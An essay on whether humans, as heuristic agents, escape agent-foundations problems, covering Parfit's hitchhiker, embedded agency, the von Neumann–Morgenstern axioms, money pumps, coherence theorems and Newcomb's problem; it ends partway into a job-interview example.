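# Humans as a test of whether heuristic agents escape the problems of agent foundations

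## What is the dispute, and why are people brought into it?

Agent foundations is a research programme to develop a theory of how an agent inside the world can reason, decide, trust its successors and keep its goals. It developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI, and it draws on decision theory, logic and probability theory. Its researchers study situations in which the standard mathematical model of a rational agent breaks down. Critics answer that these problems come from the model, and that real agents never face them because they run on habits, feelings and rules of thumb. Humans are the best-studied agents of this kind, so both sides cite them.

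Both sides can claim support from an example in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a work of moral philosophy. A man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and the only other driver for miles stops. The man cannot pay now, but he promises a large reward if the driver takes him home. He is a hopeless liar, and he never does anything that he believes will be worse for himself. Paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he knows that he would not pay. The driver sees this in his face, and the man spends the night in the desert. A man disposed to keep promises at his own expense would have been taken home and been better off, even after paying the reward.

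Parfit argues that the traveller cannot simply decide to pay. The traveller can predict his own behaviour as well as the driver can, and nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. He needs a different character, and making a new resolution will not give him one.

Most people in the traveller's place would probably get the lift, because they would mean their promise to pay, the driver would see that they meant it, and they would pay once home. A critic of agent foundations can call this a counterexample, since only an artificial creature gets stuck. A defender can cite the same case as confirmation. The driver still acts on a prediction of what the traveller will do later, and ordinary people get home only because honesty or shame happens to make them people who will pay. On that reading, people do face the problem, and their characters solve it without their ever having worked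 out an answer.

Parfit was asking a different question, whether a theory of self-interest defeats itself. But he thought that most people, for most of their lives, would probably be worse off if they never acted against their own interest. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a later retelling on LessWrong, the online forum where much of the dispute has taken place, makes the traveller and the driver perfectly selfish, ideal players of games, and makes the driver an expert at reading faces. Critics are suspicious because this idealization is part of the set-up.

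### Two contrasts that are easy to run together

An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value, under one fixed scale of values. For each act *a* it computes

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* if *a*) × U(*o*)

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P is the probability of an outcome if the agent does *a* (how to read that "if" is itself in dispute), and U is the outcome's place on the scale. Parfit gives a small example. An act has nine chances in ten of bringing some benefit B and one chance in ten of costing twice as much as B. Its expected value is 0.9B − 0.2B, or 0.7B, so a maximizer prefers it to a certain gain of half of B.

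An agent can fit this definition without being selfish. Parfit's traveller is a maximizer who cares only about his own welfare, but a charitable maximizer could be stranded too. If he would rather send the reward to famine relief, where it would do more good than it would for the driver, a driver who can read his intentions will leave him behind. A maximizer who valued promise-keeping for its own sake would get the lift. The traveller is stranded because he would decide again whether to pay after getting the lift, and would give his promise no weight.

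A heuristic agent acts on many rules of thumb, habits and feelings instead of one calculation over all options. The person who pays the driver because debts are debts, or because not paying would feel shabby, is acting this way. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls it a commonplace of economics and psychology that real people are not expected-utility maximizers, and it separates two uses of the model: as a description of how people choose and as an ideal for them to aim at. The description can fail while the ideal stands. People are also a mixture. As the LessWrong essay *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* observes, they sometimes calculate, seek power and shield their goals from change, much as a maximizer would, and at other times follow friendships, roles and traditions with no such calculation in view. ("VNM" stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern, who gave expected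 utility its classic mathematical footing.)

The other contrast concerns where the agent stands. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces it with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, since he is not in the game. For him the game is a function from button presses to pictures, and choosing well means finding the input with the best output. The formal version of Alexei is AIXI, a model by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so it could not exist inside any of the worlds it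 considers.

An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on, smaller than that world and made of the same material. Suppose Emmy is such an agent. Her choice is itself a fact about the world, and since she will do only one thing, it is unclear what it means for that thing to be better than the others. Because she is smaller than the world, she cannot store an accurate model of it. She may change herself in ways that damage her original goals. And because she is made of the same material as everything else, there is no fixed channel through which all influence has to pass. The definition in LessWrong's *Embedded Agency* expressly includes human beings.

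How an agent chooses is separate from whether it is part of the world it acts in. AIXI maximizes and is outside its world, whereas people use heuristics and are part of theirs. If the problems of agent foundations come from maximizing, people should be free of them, but if they come from being part of the world, people should have them too, however they reason.

Four of these problems have recognisable human counterparts:

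- Being predicted: others act now on what they expect you to decide later.
- Value drift: what you ultimately care about changes over time, so your later self may undo what you are working for today.
- Self-trust: you have to rely on beliefs and choices that you will have later and cannot inspect now.
- Ontology shift: you find out that the world contains different basic things from the ones you supposed, and your values referred to the old ones.

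Demski and Garrabrant group the problems differently. They put value drift and self-trust under "robust delegation", the problem of handing one's goals to a more capable successor, and they note that an agent that learns over time faces this problem too. An ordinary person therefore faces it as they age, because their older self is a successor. Demski and Garrabrant also discuss conflict between the parts of a single agent, which in people looks like weakness of will.

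*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022), whose title uses an older name for much of the agent foundations agenda, sorts proponents' claims about what solutions would be good for. The most modest claim is that the work adds something useful to AI safety. A more ambitious one is that nobody can make advanced AI safe while still confused about what agency is, so reducing that confusion is the point even if no finished theory results. Other proponents hope for a theory exact enough to build a safe agent from the ground up, or one that could predict the behaviour of any agent. The human case matters most for this last hope, because a theory of any agent has to cover people. It matters less to someone who wants a recipe for building one safe agent, since the recipe could succeed without describing people at all.

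### The dissolution argument

The critics' argument comes in several wordings. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. The problems of agent foundations come from modelling agents as ideal expected-utility maximizers.
2. Capable agents, both those that exist and those that evolution or machine training will go on to produce, are heuristic agents.
3. A problem that comes from a model does not arise for agents that the model fails to describe.
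4. So the problems do not arise for capable agents, and theories that address them will be of little use.

*Contra "Strong Coherence"*, a 2023 LessWrong post by DragonGod, puts the argument bluntly. "Strong coherence" means roughly the steady pursuit of one fixed utility function. The post denies that humans or any other animals have it, and predicts that most safety work on strongly coherent agents, including decision theory, will prove "inapplicable/useless" for aligning powerful systems. *Is "Strong Coherence" Anti-Natural?* defends the half of premise 2 about future systems, arguing that natural selection and stochastic gradient descent (which trains neural networks through many small corrections) do not produce strongly coherent systems, and that scaling the systems up does not push them that way. That part is contested. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior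 of advanced AI?* allows that any agent whose own choices can thwart its preferences may face pressure toward coherence, but adds that the pressure may often be too weak to matter.

Humans are used in premise 2 as an example of a capable agent that is not a maximizer. They are also used to support the conclusion, because they seem to get by. They hold jobs, keep promises and raise children without a theory of rational choice under prediction or a proof that their later selves are reliable. If the problems were as deep as researchers in agent foundations think, one would expect people to run into trouble with them more often.

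The opposing argument from humans accepts premise 2 and disputes premise 1. John Wentworth's *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* matches features of ordinary human life to problems on the agent-foundations list. People's values change between childhood and old age, so a promise made early can bind a later person who no longer wants to keep it. People drink to lower their own inhibitions, which is a small, deliberate change to themselves. Lying is hard because faces and voices can reveal the lie, so the easiest way to deceive others is often to deceive oneself first. These problems can arise for any creature that others can observe, that changes, and that has parts, even if it isn't a maximizer.

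The essay proves less than its title suggests, though. Wentworth asks how an AI system could work out what a human wants, and many of his examples are difficulties for that system. If a person's values change between the ages of twenty and sixty, a machine with orders to serve "her values" has a problem, but the essay does not settle whether the change is a problem for her. The list therefore shows that heuristic agents have the features from which the problems grow, but not yet that people suffer from the problems.

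The dissolution argument also has a gap in premise 1. Researchers did first describe many of these problems using idealized agents. If "come from" in premise 1 means only that, premise 3 fails, because a problem discovered in a simple model may also occur outside it. The argument needs the stronger claim that the idealization *creates* the problems. That has to be shown separately for each problem, since it could be true of some and false of others.

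Human evidence also counts unequally for the two sides. One clear case of a heuristic agent running into a problem of agent foundations without imitating a maximizer is enough to refute the claim that such agents never do. The claim is not established even if a million people manage without apparent trouble, since they may be relying on something that functions as a solution.

### What "escape" can mean

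Much of the disagreement comes from the word "escape", which covers at least four different situations.

A problem that formal agents face may never arise for people. The best candidate I know of in this literature is a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, where people seem to choose far better than the formal agent does. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that cares only about money, knows its own source code, and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that the five brings more than the ten, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Suppose it proved the sentence "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing". It would then take the five, and the sentence would be true, because logic counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true. So the program can prove that a proof of the sentence would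 make it true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, any sentence with that property has a proof. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the five.

Using probabilities does not obviously solve the problem. An agent that is certain of taking the five assigns the ten a probability of zero, so calculating the expected value of taking the ten requires dividing zero by zero. People take the ten. Perhaps the problem never arises for them because they don't make such choices by proving theorems about themselves. Or perhaps people have a working way to imagine an option they know they will not choose, and the program lacks it. Demski and Garrabrant lean toward the second reading, since they ask how real agents manage this and treat it as something still to be explained.

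A problem may also arise and do no harm. Someone who learns in physics class that a table is mostly empty space changes her basic picture of the world, but she still wants a table. Or people may manage a problem without solving it. The traveller who pays out of shame gets home, though he may be unable to say why it makes sense to pay for a lift he has already had, and shame may not be enough to make him pay if the reward is larger or he dislikes the driver. Finally, a problem may do damage. An honest traveller whose nervousness the driver mistakes for deceit spends the night in the desert, just like the liar in Parfit's example.

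The dissolution argument claims that the problems never arise. The claim that they arise but do no harm is weaker, and it needs evidence about outcomes instead. If people manage the problems, then the problems are real and something is holding them off. A similar point came up in a discussion beneath Wentworth's essay. One commenter argued that common sense already handles most of the difficulties with human values, and that useful AI systems will need common sense anyway. The reply was that people can know how to handle a problem without anyone knowing how to build that ability into a machine.

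There are four questions to ask about each problem. Does it arise for people outside philosophers' examples? Do people solve it, meaning they have a method that works for reasons they could state and that holds up in unfamiliar cases? If not, how do they cope: through feeling, habit, other people or law, or because the hard version seldom comes up? And what do they lose as a result?

The last question is easy to leave out because people rarely recognize such losses. Parfit has an example of this too. Kate is a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She works until she collapses, and is then depressed for a while. With a weaker desire she would avoid the collapses but find her work boring, which would be worse for her, so she keeps the desire and accepts the collapses and depression. The honest traveller is in a similar position every time he hands over a reward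 that nobody could have made him pay. If his problem never arose, it would be hard to say what he gets in return.

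## In what sense are people not expected-utility maximizers, and what does it cost them?

One premise of the dissolution argument is that people are not expected-utility maximizers. But people can fall short of the definition in different ways. Someone may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, or have no ranking between two options, or know exactly what she wants but be bad at arithmetic. Some of these failings do a lot of harm and others may do none, so it helps to consider each part of the definition separately.

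### The axioms and the Allais choices

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit the expected-utility formula, for some scale of values, if and only if they meet four conditions. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and a sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, you prefer one of them, or you are exactly indifferent.
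- Transitivity: if you like X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, you like X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if you prefer X to Y, you also prefer a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, and likewise for any other odds.
- Continuity: if you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z beats Y when X is likely enough, and loses to Y when Z is likely enough.

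All four conditions concern the pattern of a person's preferences, not the thinking behind them. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, the principle of maximizing expected utility specifies which acts to choose and does not require any calculation. A person could live entirely by habit and still qualify, if the habits happened to produce the right pattern. So to show that people aren't maximizers, one needs choices that break a condition, not just evidence that they use rules of thumb.

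The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known ones in the 1950s. Suppose you draw one of 100 numbered tickets at random, and four gambles pay as follows.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Between A and B, many people take A, the certain million. Between C and D, many take D, because ten chances in a hundred feel much like eleven and the prize is five times as large. No scale of values yields both answers. Write U(5) for the utility of five million dollars, and so on. Preferring A to B means

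U(1) > 0.10 U(5) + 0.89 U(1) + 0.01 U(0)

and subtracting 0.89 U(1) from both sides leaves 0.11 U(1) > 0.10 U(5) + 0.01 U(0). Preferring D to C means

0.10 U(5) + 0.90 U(0) > 0.11 U(1) + 0.89 U(0)

and subtracting 0.89 U(0) leaves 0.10 U(5) + 0.01 U(0) > 0.11 U(1), which is the reverse. The table shows that the failure is one of Independence. Tickets 12–100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. If you cover that column, the two choices are identical.

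People who choose A and D can defend their choices by counting regret as part of the outcome. Someone who takes B and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain million and may regret it for years, whereas someone who takes D and draws ticket 1 has lost a gamble he expected to lose. The "nothing" under B is then worse than the "nothing" under D, so U(0) stands for two different numbers and the contradiction disappears. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* accepts defenses of this kind and holds that its version of the model has room for people who care about risk, fairness or regret. On that view, people who choose A and D may be maximizers whose outcomes the table lists wrongly.

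### Does every behaviour maximize something?

This defence has no mathematical limit. We can assign utility 1 to the history of the world in which a person does exactly what she does in her life, and 0 to every other history. Each of her acts then maximizes utility, and the same construction works for a stone rolling downhill. Had she lived differently, a different function would have fitted equally well, so nobody can use the function to predict what she will do next.

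It also leaves no room for mistakes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Saying "181 and 457" would win the money, but almost nobody will say it. A person who stays silent would have spoken at once if she had seen the answer, and she will be annoyed when she hears it, so her silence doesn't show that she values silence at more than £100.

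The wording of a question raises the same difficulty. In experiments where an act would save exactly 600 of 1,000 people in danger, participants favour it more when its description mentions 600 survivors than when it mentions 400 deaths. A utility function could assign higher utility to choosing options whose descriptions mention survivors, but most people would deny on reflection that they care much about the description.

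Whether people are expected-utility maximizers depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are described so finely that they include the phrasing of the question, everyone is a maximizer and the claim is empty. People are not maximizers if outcomes include only things they admit to caring about, such as money and lives. The Allais choices fall somewhere in between, because regret could reasonably count as part of an outcome.

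### A money pump, with and without foresight

The money pump is the standard argument that breaking the axioms is bad for you. In an example from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), an academic in 1955 holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The alternatives are B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the title is better and the pay only slightly lower. But she prefers C to A, because it pays a lot more. Each preference sounds sensible, and together they form a cycle, which violates Transitivity.

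The dean charges her $20 for each exchange. She pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now holds the contract she started with, is $60 poorer, and has the same reason as before to pay for C.

Gustafsson doesn't find this version very convincing, since it works only on someone who never looks ahead. If she knows the dean's plan, she can see that once she holds B she will pay to get A back, so accepting B would leave her with A after paying three fees. She would rather keep C, so she stops there, having paid $20 for a contract she preferred to her own.

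Looking ahead does not protect her if the dean changes the order of his offers. Suppose he offers to leave her contract alone if she pays him $20 now. If she refuses, he will offer her B for free, and if she refuses that too, he will offer her C for free. She reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take C over A, so at the middle offer she would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. Today's choice is therefore between B and A with $20 less, and if her preference for A over B is worth more than $20 to her, she pays. She knows the whole arrangement and still pays to keep a contract she could have kept for free by refusing both later offers.

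She could escape if she could resolve today to refuse both offers and then actually refuse them, though Gustafsson argues against this solution. Parfit's traveller needed a similar ability to make a present resolution govern a later choice, and lacked it. The agent could also escape if she disliked, for its own sake, the outcome of paying for something she could have kept. This is the redescription move again, and how plausible it is depends on whether she really has that dislike.

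People who give the Allais answers can lose money too. Suppose one of them holds C, and would choose a sure million over a 10-in-11 chance of five million. She pays a dollar to exchange C for D. The organiser then looks at her ticket and announces whether its number is above 11. If it is, she wins nothing and is a dollar down. If it isn't, she has a 10-in-11 chance of five million, and pays another dollar to change back to the million. Either way, she would have been richer if she had kept C. This simple version doesn't work on someone who predicts that she will change back, because she has no reason to pay for D.

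### Are people pumped in fact?

Much of the evidence that people have circular preferences goes back to a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky. He offered each participant all ten pairs of five gambles, 20 times each. Since people did not always choose the same gamble from a pair, he counted them as preferring the one they chose more than half the time, and looked for circles in those preferences.

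Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) object to this step in *Transitivity of Preferences*. They describe a student who meets his adviser three times a week and always lets her pick between two places on campus. She teaches in a different building each day and picks whichever place is nearer, so her ranking varies from day to day but is consistent on any given day. Taken together, her choices still look circular, because she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, in each case two times in three.

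Some patterns, however, cannot come from a mixture of consistent rankings. Another student's adviser picks the alumni center over the library 90% of the time, and the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time. Both rankings must then hold together on at least 80% of occasions, and on all of those he must also rank the alumni center over the coffee shop. If he picks it only 70% of the time, something is wrong. In general, where P(xy) is the probability of choosing x over y,

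P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1

The student's own adviser meets this exactly (2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1), but the other adviser violates it (0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1). Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to Tversky's data and many other sets of human and animal choices, and found no more violations than a 5% error rate would produce by chance.

The economist Steven Humphrey describes many experiments in which people systematically violate transitivity in the direction regret theory predicts. He examines whether they do so because they anticipate regret or because they give an event more weight when the experimenter splits it in two. Regenwetter and colleagues reply that common ways of counting circular preferences across participants are unreliable, and that one of them can confirm two incompatible theories on the same data. Later attempts to reproduce Tversky's pattern found few individuals who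 showed it. Stable circular preferences are probably rare, or at least nobody has reliably demonstrated them.

A person whose ranking of options changes with her mood is not maximizing one fixed utility function, even if she is consistent at every moment. She can still lose money to anyone who can tell when her mood has changed and charges her each time she changes her mind.

Preference reversal is a better-documented way to lose money. Experimenters ask participants to choose between a bet with a good chance of a small prize and a bet with a small chance of a large one, and to say what each bet is worth to them. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet but values it at $4 and the long shot at $6. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for $6, let her swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for $4, leaving her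 with neither bet and $2 less than she started with.

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, took participants whose choices between bets conflicted with the prices they put on them and ran them through money pumps, which are cycles of losing trades. Participants quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they applied the lesson to new pairs of bets. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept in Repeated Markets*, report that later researchers found the lesson carried over even to hypothetical questions about seeing a grizzly bear, and that merely explaining a money pump to people had similar effects.

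People can be money-pumped, but they stop falling for it within a few minutes, at least in that sort of task. Loomes and colleagues doubt that this tells us much about ordinary life, where a loss rarely follows so quickly and obviously from the choice that caused it. They ran repeated markets in which nobody exploited anybody. With experience, the gap between what people would pay for a thing and what they would accept to part with it shrank, but preference reversals did not diminish. In an earlier experiment, reversals became less lopsided over repeated auctions, but participants were adjusting their asking prices towards the prices they had just seen, which can make a reversal disappear without anyone's preferences becoming more consistent.

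Loomes and colleagues add that transparent money pumping is usually found only in confidence tricks, and that people's immunity to these probably comes from simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door. This matters for the dissolution argument because someone who follows such a rule is safe from pumps without having fixed her preferences. The forum post *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* looked for everyday cases and found near misses, such as overdraft fees and the exploitation of addiction. These looked like swindles or personal failings, whereas a true pump should feel to its victim like a series of gratifying purchases. One explanation the post considers for the lack of true pumps is that the gains on each trade are too small to be worth an exploiter's trouble. Whole industries may still exploit weaknesses other than circular preferences.

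Shopping records give a rough idea of how much money is at stake. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) uses supermarket scanner data on the food purchases of 494 households in an American city from June 1991 to June 1993. Suppose that coffee costs $2 and tea $1 in one month, and a household buys three packets of coffee and one of tea for $7. The next month the prices are reversed, and it buys one packet of coffee and three of tea, again spending $7. Each time it could have bought the other basket for $5, so no stable ranking of baskets explains both purchases if the household always prefers to have more money. A trader who bought each basket in the month when it was cheap and sold it to the household in the other month would make $4 on the household's $14 of spending, or about 29%.

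By this standard, 396 of the 494 households were inconsistent at some point. The sums were small, typically about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 for a household spending the average $213 a month. Echenique and colleagues could not rule out that errors in the recorded prices explained even these sums, although they note that their test leans towards this conclusion. The $12.80 is what a hypothetical trader could have extracted, and no household actually lost it. The data also describe households of several people rather than individuals. Grocery shopping involves no gambles, so the data test whether shoppers have a stable ranking but not whether they satisfy Independence. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) extends this approach and distinguishes two kinds of money pump that correspond to two versions of utility maximization.

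Poorer, older and less educated households had more severe violations. Choi and colleagues found some of the same patterns in a large field experiment, using a different index of consistency. Inconsistency may make people poor, but the correlation fits equally well with poverty making people inconsistent, since someone short of money and time may have to buy whatever is in reach, or with schooling improving both income and consistency.

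### What do coherence theorems prove?

If people lose so little by breaking the axioms, perhaps more capable agents would lose little too. Many writers on AI safety have argued against this by appealing to "coherence theorems", which are supposed to show that any agent that isn't an expected-utility maximizer is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. These writers conclude that capable agents will be maximizers because they will avoid such strategies.

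The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that no theorem shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects the formula with the four conditions but does not concern losses. "Dutch book" arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they apply only to beliefs. They show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes Completeness and Transitivity. That leaves money pumps. Gustafsson's pumps for the other conditions assume Completeness, so the money-pump argument depends heavily on whether an agent without complete preferences can be pumped.

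People seem to have what Thornley calls preferential gaps, in which they prefer neither of two options and a small improvement to one doesn't settle the choice. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If you were exactly indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make you choose it, but for most people who prefer neither, it wouldn't. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the same point about losing your hearing and losing the ability to walk, where an extra £10 on one side may make no difference.

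An exploiter can use a gap to take money from you. Suppose you own the egg and he offers you the album for it. You don't prefer the egg, so you might accept. He then offers the egg back for the album plus a dollar. You don't prefer the album, so you might accept again, which leaves you with the egg and a dollar poorer. But your preferences didn't require either trade. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything you rank below an option you have already turned down. Under this policy, once you have traded away the egg, you won't accept the egg minus a dollar. If your strict preferences are transitive, you know the offers in advance and you can look ahead, the policy never makes you act against a preference, and it protects you from every money pump of this type.

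Gustafsson's arguments rule out Thornley's policy by assuming that only the options still open should affect what it is rational to choose, an assumption he defends only in a late section. Under Thornley's policy, an option that is no longer available can matter. People often treat past offers this way. A woman who turned down a good job in Paris to stay near her parents is unlikely to take a worse job in Paris next year, unless something has changed. I think the disagreement is about whether that is a sensible policy or a superstition about the past.

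John Wentworth has defended another way to picture an agent with gaps in its preferences, as a committee of maximizers who accept a trade only if all of them agree to it. If one member cares about the egg and another about the album, they never swap one for the other. Nobody can lead them through a cycle of trades, but what they end up with depends on what they started with.

However, vetoes can make an agent miss a guaranteed gain. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone who thinks the probability of some event is anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. She can take a bet that pays £1.40 if the event happens and costs £1 if it doesn't, and then a bet with the payoffs reversed. A committee member who puts the probability at 0.2 values the first bet at 0.2 × £1.40 − 0.8 × £1, a loss of 52p, and vetoes it. A member who puts it at 0.8 vetoes the second bet for the same reason. Taking both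 bets would guarantee a gain of 40p. The committee hasn't been money-pumped, but it has missed that gain because it considered the offers one at a time.

Critics of Thornley's post mostly attacked its title. One commenter preferred a looser definition, on which a coherence theorem shows that if you don't act against your own interests in some particular sense, you can be viewed as having some particular kind of consistency. Several coherence theorems exist by that definition. Another commenter thought the post needed a stronger case against Completeness and against other ways of constructing exploitation arguments. Some of the disagreement comes from confusing two claims. *Money pumping*, a post that defends the axioms, opens with the claim that you are vulnerable to pumps only to the extent that you deviate from the axioms, so obeying them protects you. Thornley disputes the converse, that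 breaking them exposes you.

The debate has since shifted to whether the axioms model actual agents well. In a 2025 exchange, a defender compared them to Newton's theory of gravity, which is incomplete but should not be discarded for its flaws. A critic replied that Newton's theory is accurate in nearly every everyday setting and physicists know where it fails, whereas people, other animals and language models routinely depart from utility maximization, and nobody has a rule for when the model can be trusted. Another participant thought the axioms also describe companies and states poorly. He objected too that the model assumes computation takes no time or resources, and that it implies clever people revise only their beliefs in response to evidence, never what they want.

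I find the reply persuasive as a description of how people behave, but it does not settle what would happen to an agent under pressure. Chu and Chu's participants became consistent when inconsistency cost them money within minutes, so the axioms may describe people rather well in the few situations where someone is ready to profit from their inconsistency.

### What people do instead

Limits on computation explain much of what people do. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a robot with opinions about 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. To have a probability for every combination of answers, it must store 2⁵⁰ numbers (more than a quadrillion) and revise them all whenever it learns something, which no brain can do.

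One alternative is to take the first option that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. This can be the best available policy. Suppose you are looking for a flat, each flat is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100 for you, and the time and trouble of each viewing subtracts 2 points from your result. If you take the first flat that scores above 80, you will end up with one worth 90 on average after about five viewings, for a net result of 80. No other policy does better on average. Viewing a hundred flats and taking the best would get you one worth about 99, but you would lose 200 points on the viewings.

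The standard has to be about right, though. On average, someone who accepts anything above 50 nets 71, which isn't bad, but someone who holds out for 95 needs about twenty viewings and nets 57.5. A satisficer who moves to a city with worse flats and keeps her old standard may search for a very long time, and she can't learn why from the rule itself.

Resource rationality is the idea that people make good use of limited time and brainpower. On this view, an agent that stopped to work out the best option every time would usually do worse than one that just acted, because working it out takes time and effort. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* concludes that habits and heuristics may often be efficient techniques for maximizing expected utility, rather than alternatives to it. If this were true of all human heuristics, premise 2 would be doubtful, because heuristic agents would be maximizers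 with limited time and brainpower.

Many people turn down a coin toss that would win them £110 or lose them £100, giving up £5 on average each time. With sums that small, it is hard to see what they gain by refusing. Prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, attributes these refusals to a general tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. That tendency might have helped people when a loss could mean starvation, or it may just be a quirk.

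Plans are a clearer case of a worthwhile shortcut. Once you have decided to walk to the shop for soap, you don't reconsider at every step, although you could turn round or start running at any point. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that people attach some value to carrying out an intention, and that this spares them from deciding again unless something surprising happens. This also keeps them walking when the original decision was a mistake.

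## Do people face Newcomb-like problems in ordinary life?

Philosophers have mostly used one puzzle to study what happens when others predict your choices. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) introduced it to philosophers. You have two boxes in front of you. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a woman with an excellent record of predicting such choices predicted yours. She put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. You know all of this, and nothing you do now will change what is in the boxes.

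| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column you get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so leaving the transparent box behind looks foolish. But nearly everyone who leaves it goes home with $1,000,000, and nearly everyone who takes both goes home with $1,000.

The two sides read the "if" in the expected-utility formula differently. Under evidential decision theory, you ask how likely each state of the world is given that you perform the act, even when the act is only a sign of that state. Under causal decision theory, your act does not alter the probability of anything it cannot influence. If *s* is a state that you can't influence, such as whether the million is in the box, the two rules are:

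evidential value of *a* = Σ P(*s* given *a*) × U(*a* and *s*)

causal value of *a* = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a* and *s*)

In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, Gallow explains that an evidential reasoner takes the act that gives her the best news about the world, while a causal reasoner takes the act that does most to improve it.

Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p*, whichever choice you make, and you value only the money. By the evidential rule, taking one box is worth 1,000,000*p*. If you take both, you get $1,000 when she foresaw it and $1,001,000 when she didn't, so taking both is worth

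1,000*p* + 1,001,000(1 − *p*) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*

Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p*. By the evidential rule, one box is worth 1,000,000*p* and both are worth 1,000,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000, so one box is better when *p* > 0.5005. By the causal rule, *p* doesn't matter. If *q* is your probability that the million is already there, one box is worth 1,000,000*q* and both are worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000.

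A predictor barely better than a coin is enough for the evidential rule here because the temptation is so small compared with the prize. In general, for a sure sum *t* and a prize *M*, the predictor's accuracy *p* must exceed 1/2 + *t*/(2*M*). If *t* is half of *M*, the predictor has to be right more than three times in four, and if they are equal, no predictor is good enough. Everyday temptations are rarely as small as a thousandth of what is at stake, so a weak impression of somebody's character is usually not accurate enough.

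*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defends the causal rule with the example of a friend who has looked inside the opaque box. Whatever she saw, she would advise you to take both boxes, so you already know what a better-informed person would recommend. One-boxers reply that they end up richer. Two-boxers answer that business-class passengers are also richer than average, but flying business class did not make them rich.

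Parfit's stranded traveller is in a similar position. The driver is the predictor, the lift is the million, and the reward the traveller promised is the thousand he could keep. But by the time he has to pay, he is home and knows that he got the lift, as if both boxes were transparent. Paying gives him no evidence about something he already knows, so by either rule he would keep his money, and the driver, predicting this, leaves him behind. Greene (2018) makes the corresponding point in *Success-First Decision Theories* about Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where followers of both rules tend to end up poor. Someone who gets the lift and then pays is therefore following neither rule, unless she cares about something besides the money.

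### Soares's case that such problems are common

*Newcomblike problems are the norm*, a 2014 LessWrong essay by the MIRI researcher Nate Soares, argues that such problems are common because people predict one another all the time, even though few ever face Newcomb's original problem. People reveal information about how they make decisions through channels they don't control, such as posture, tone of voice, fleeting expressions and habits, and others act on it. When Soares worked at Google and needed half a dozen team leads to approve a project, he met each of them separately and stressed the parts he thought that person would like. His pitch to each lead depended on his prediction of how that lead would decide.

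People also look for this information by trying to get to know someone before they hire him, share a flat with him or go into business with him. Players of poker and of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, work hard to control what they give away.

His worked example is a job interview. A candidate arrives looking confident or shy, which settles the interviewer's attitude, and then acts boldly or timidly.

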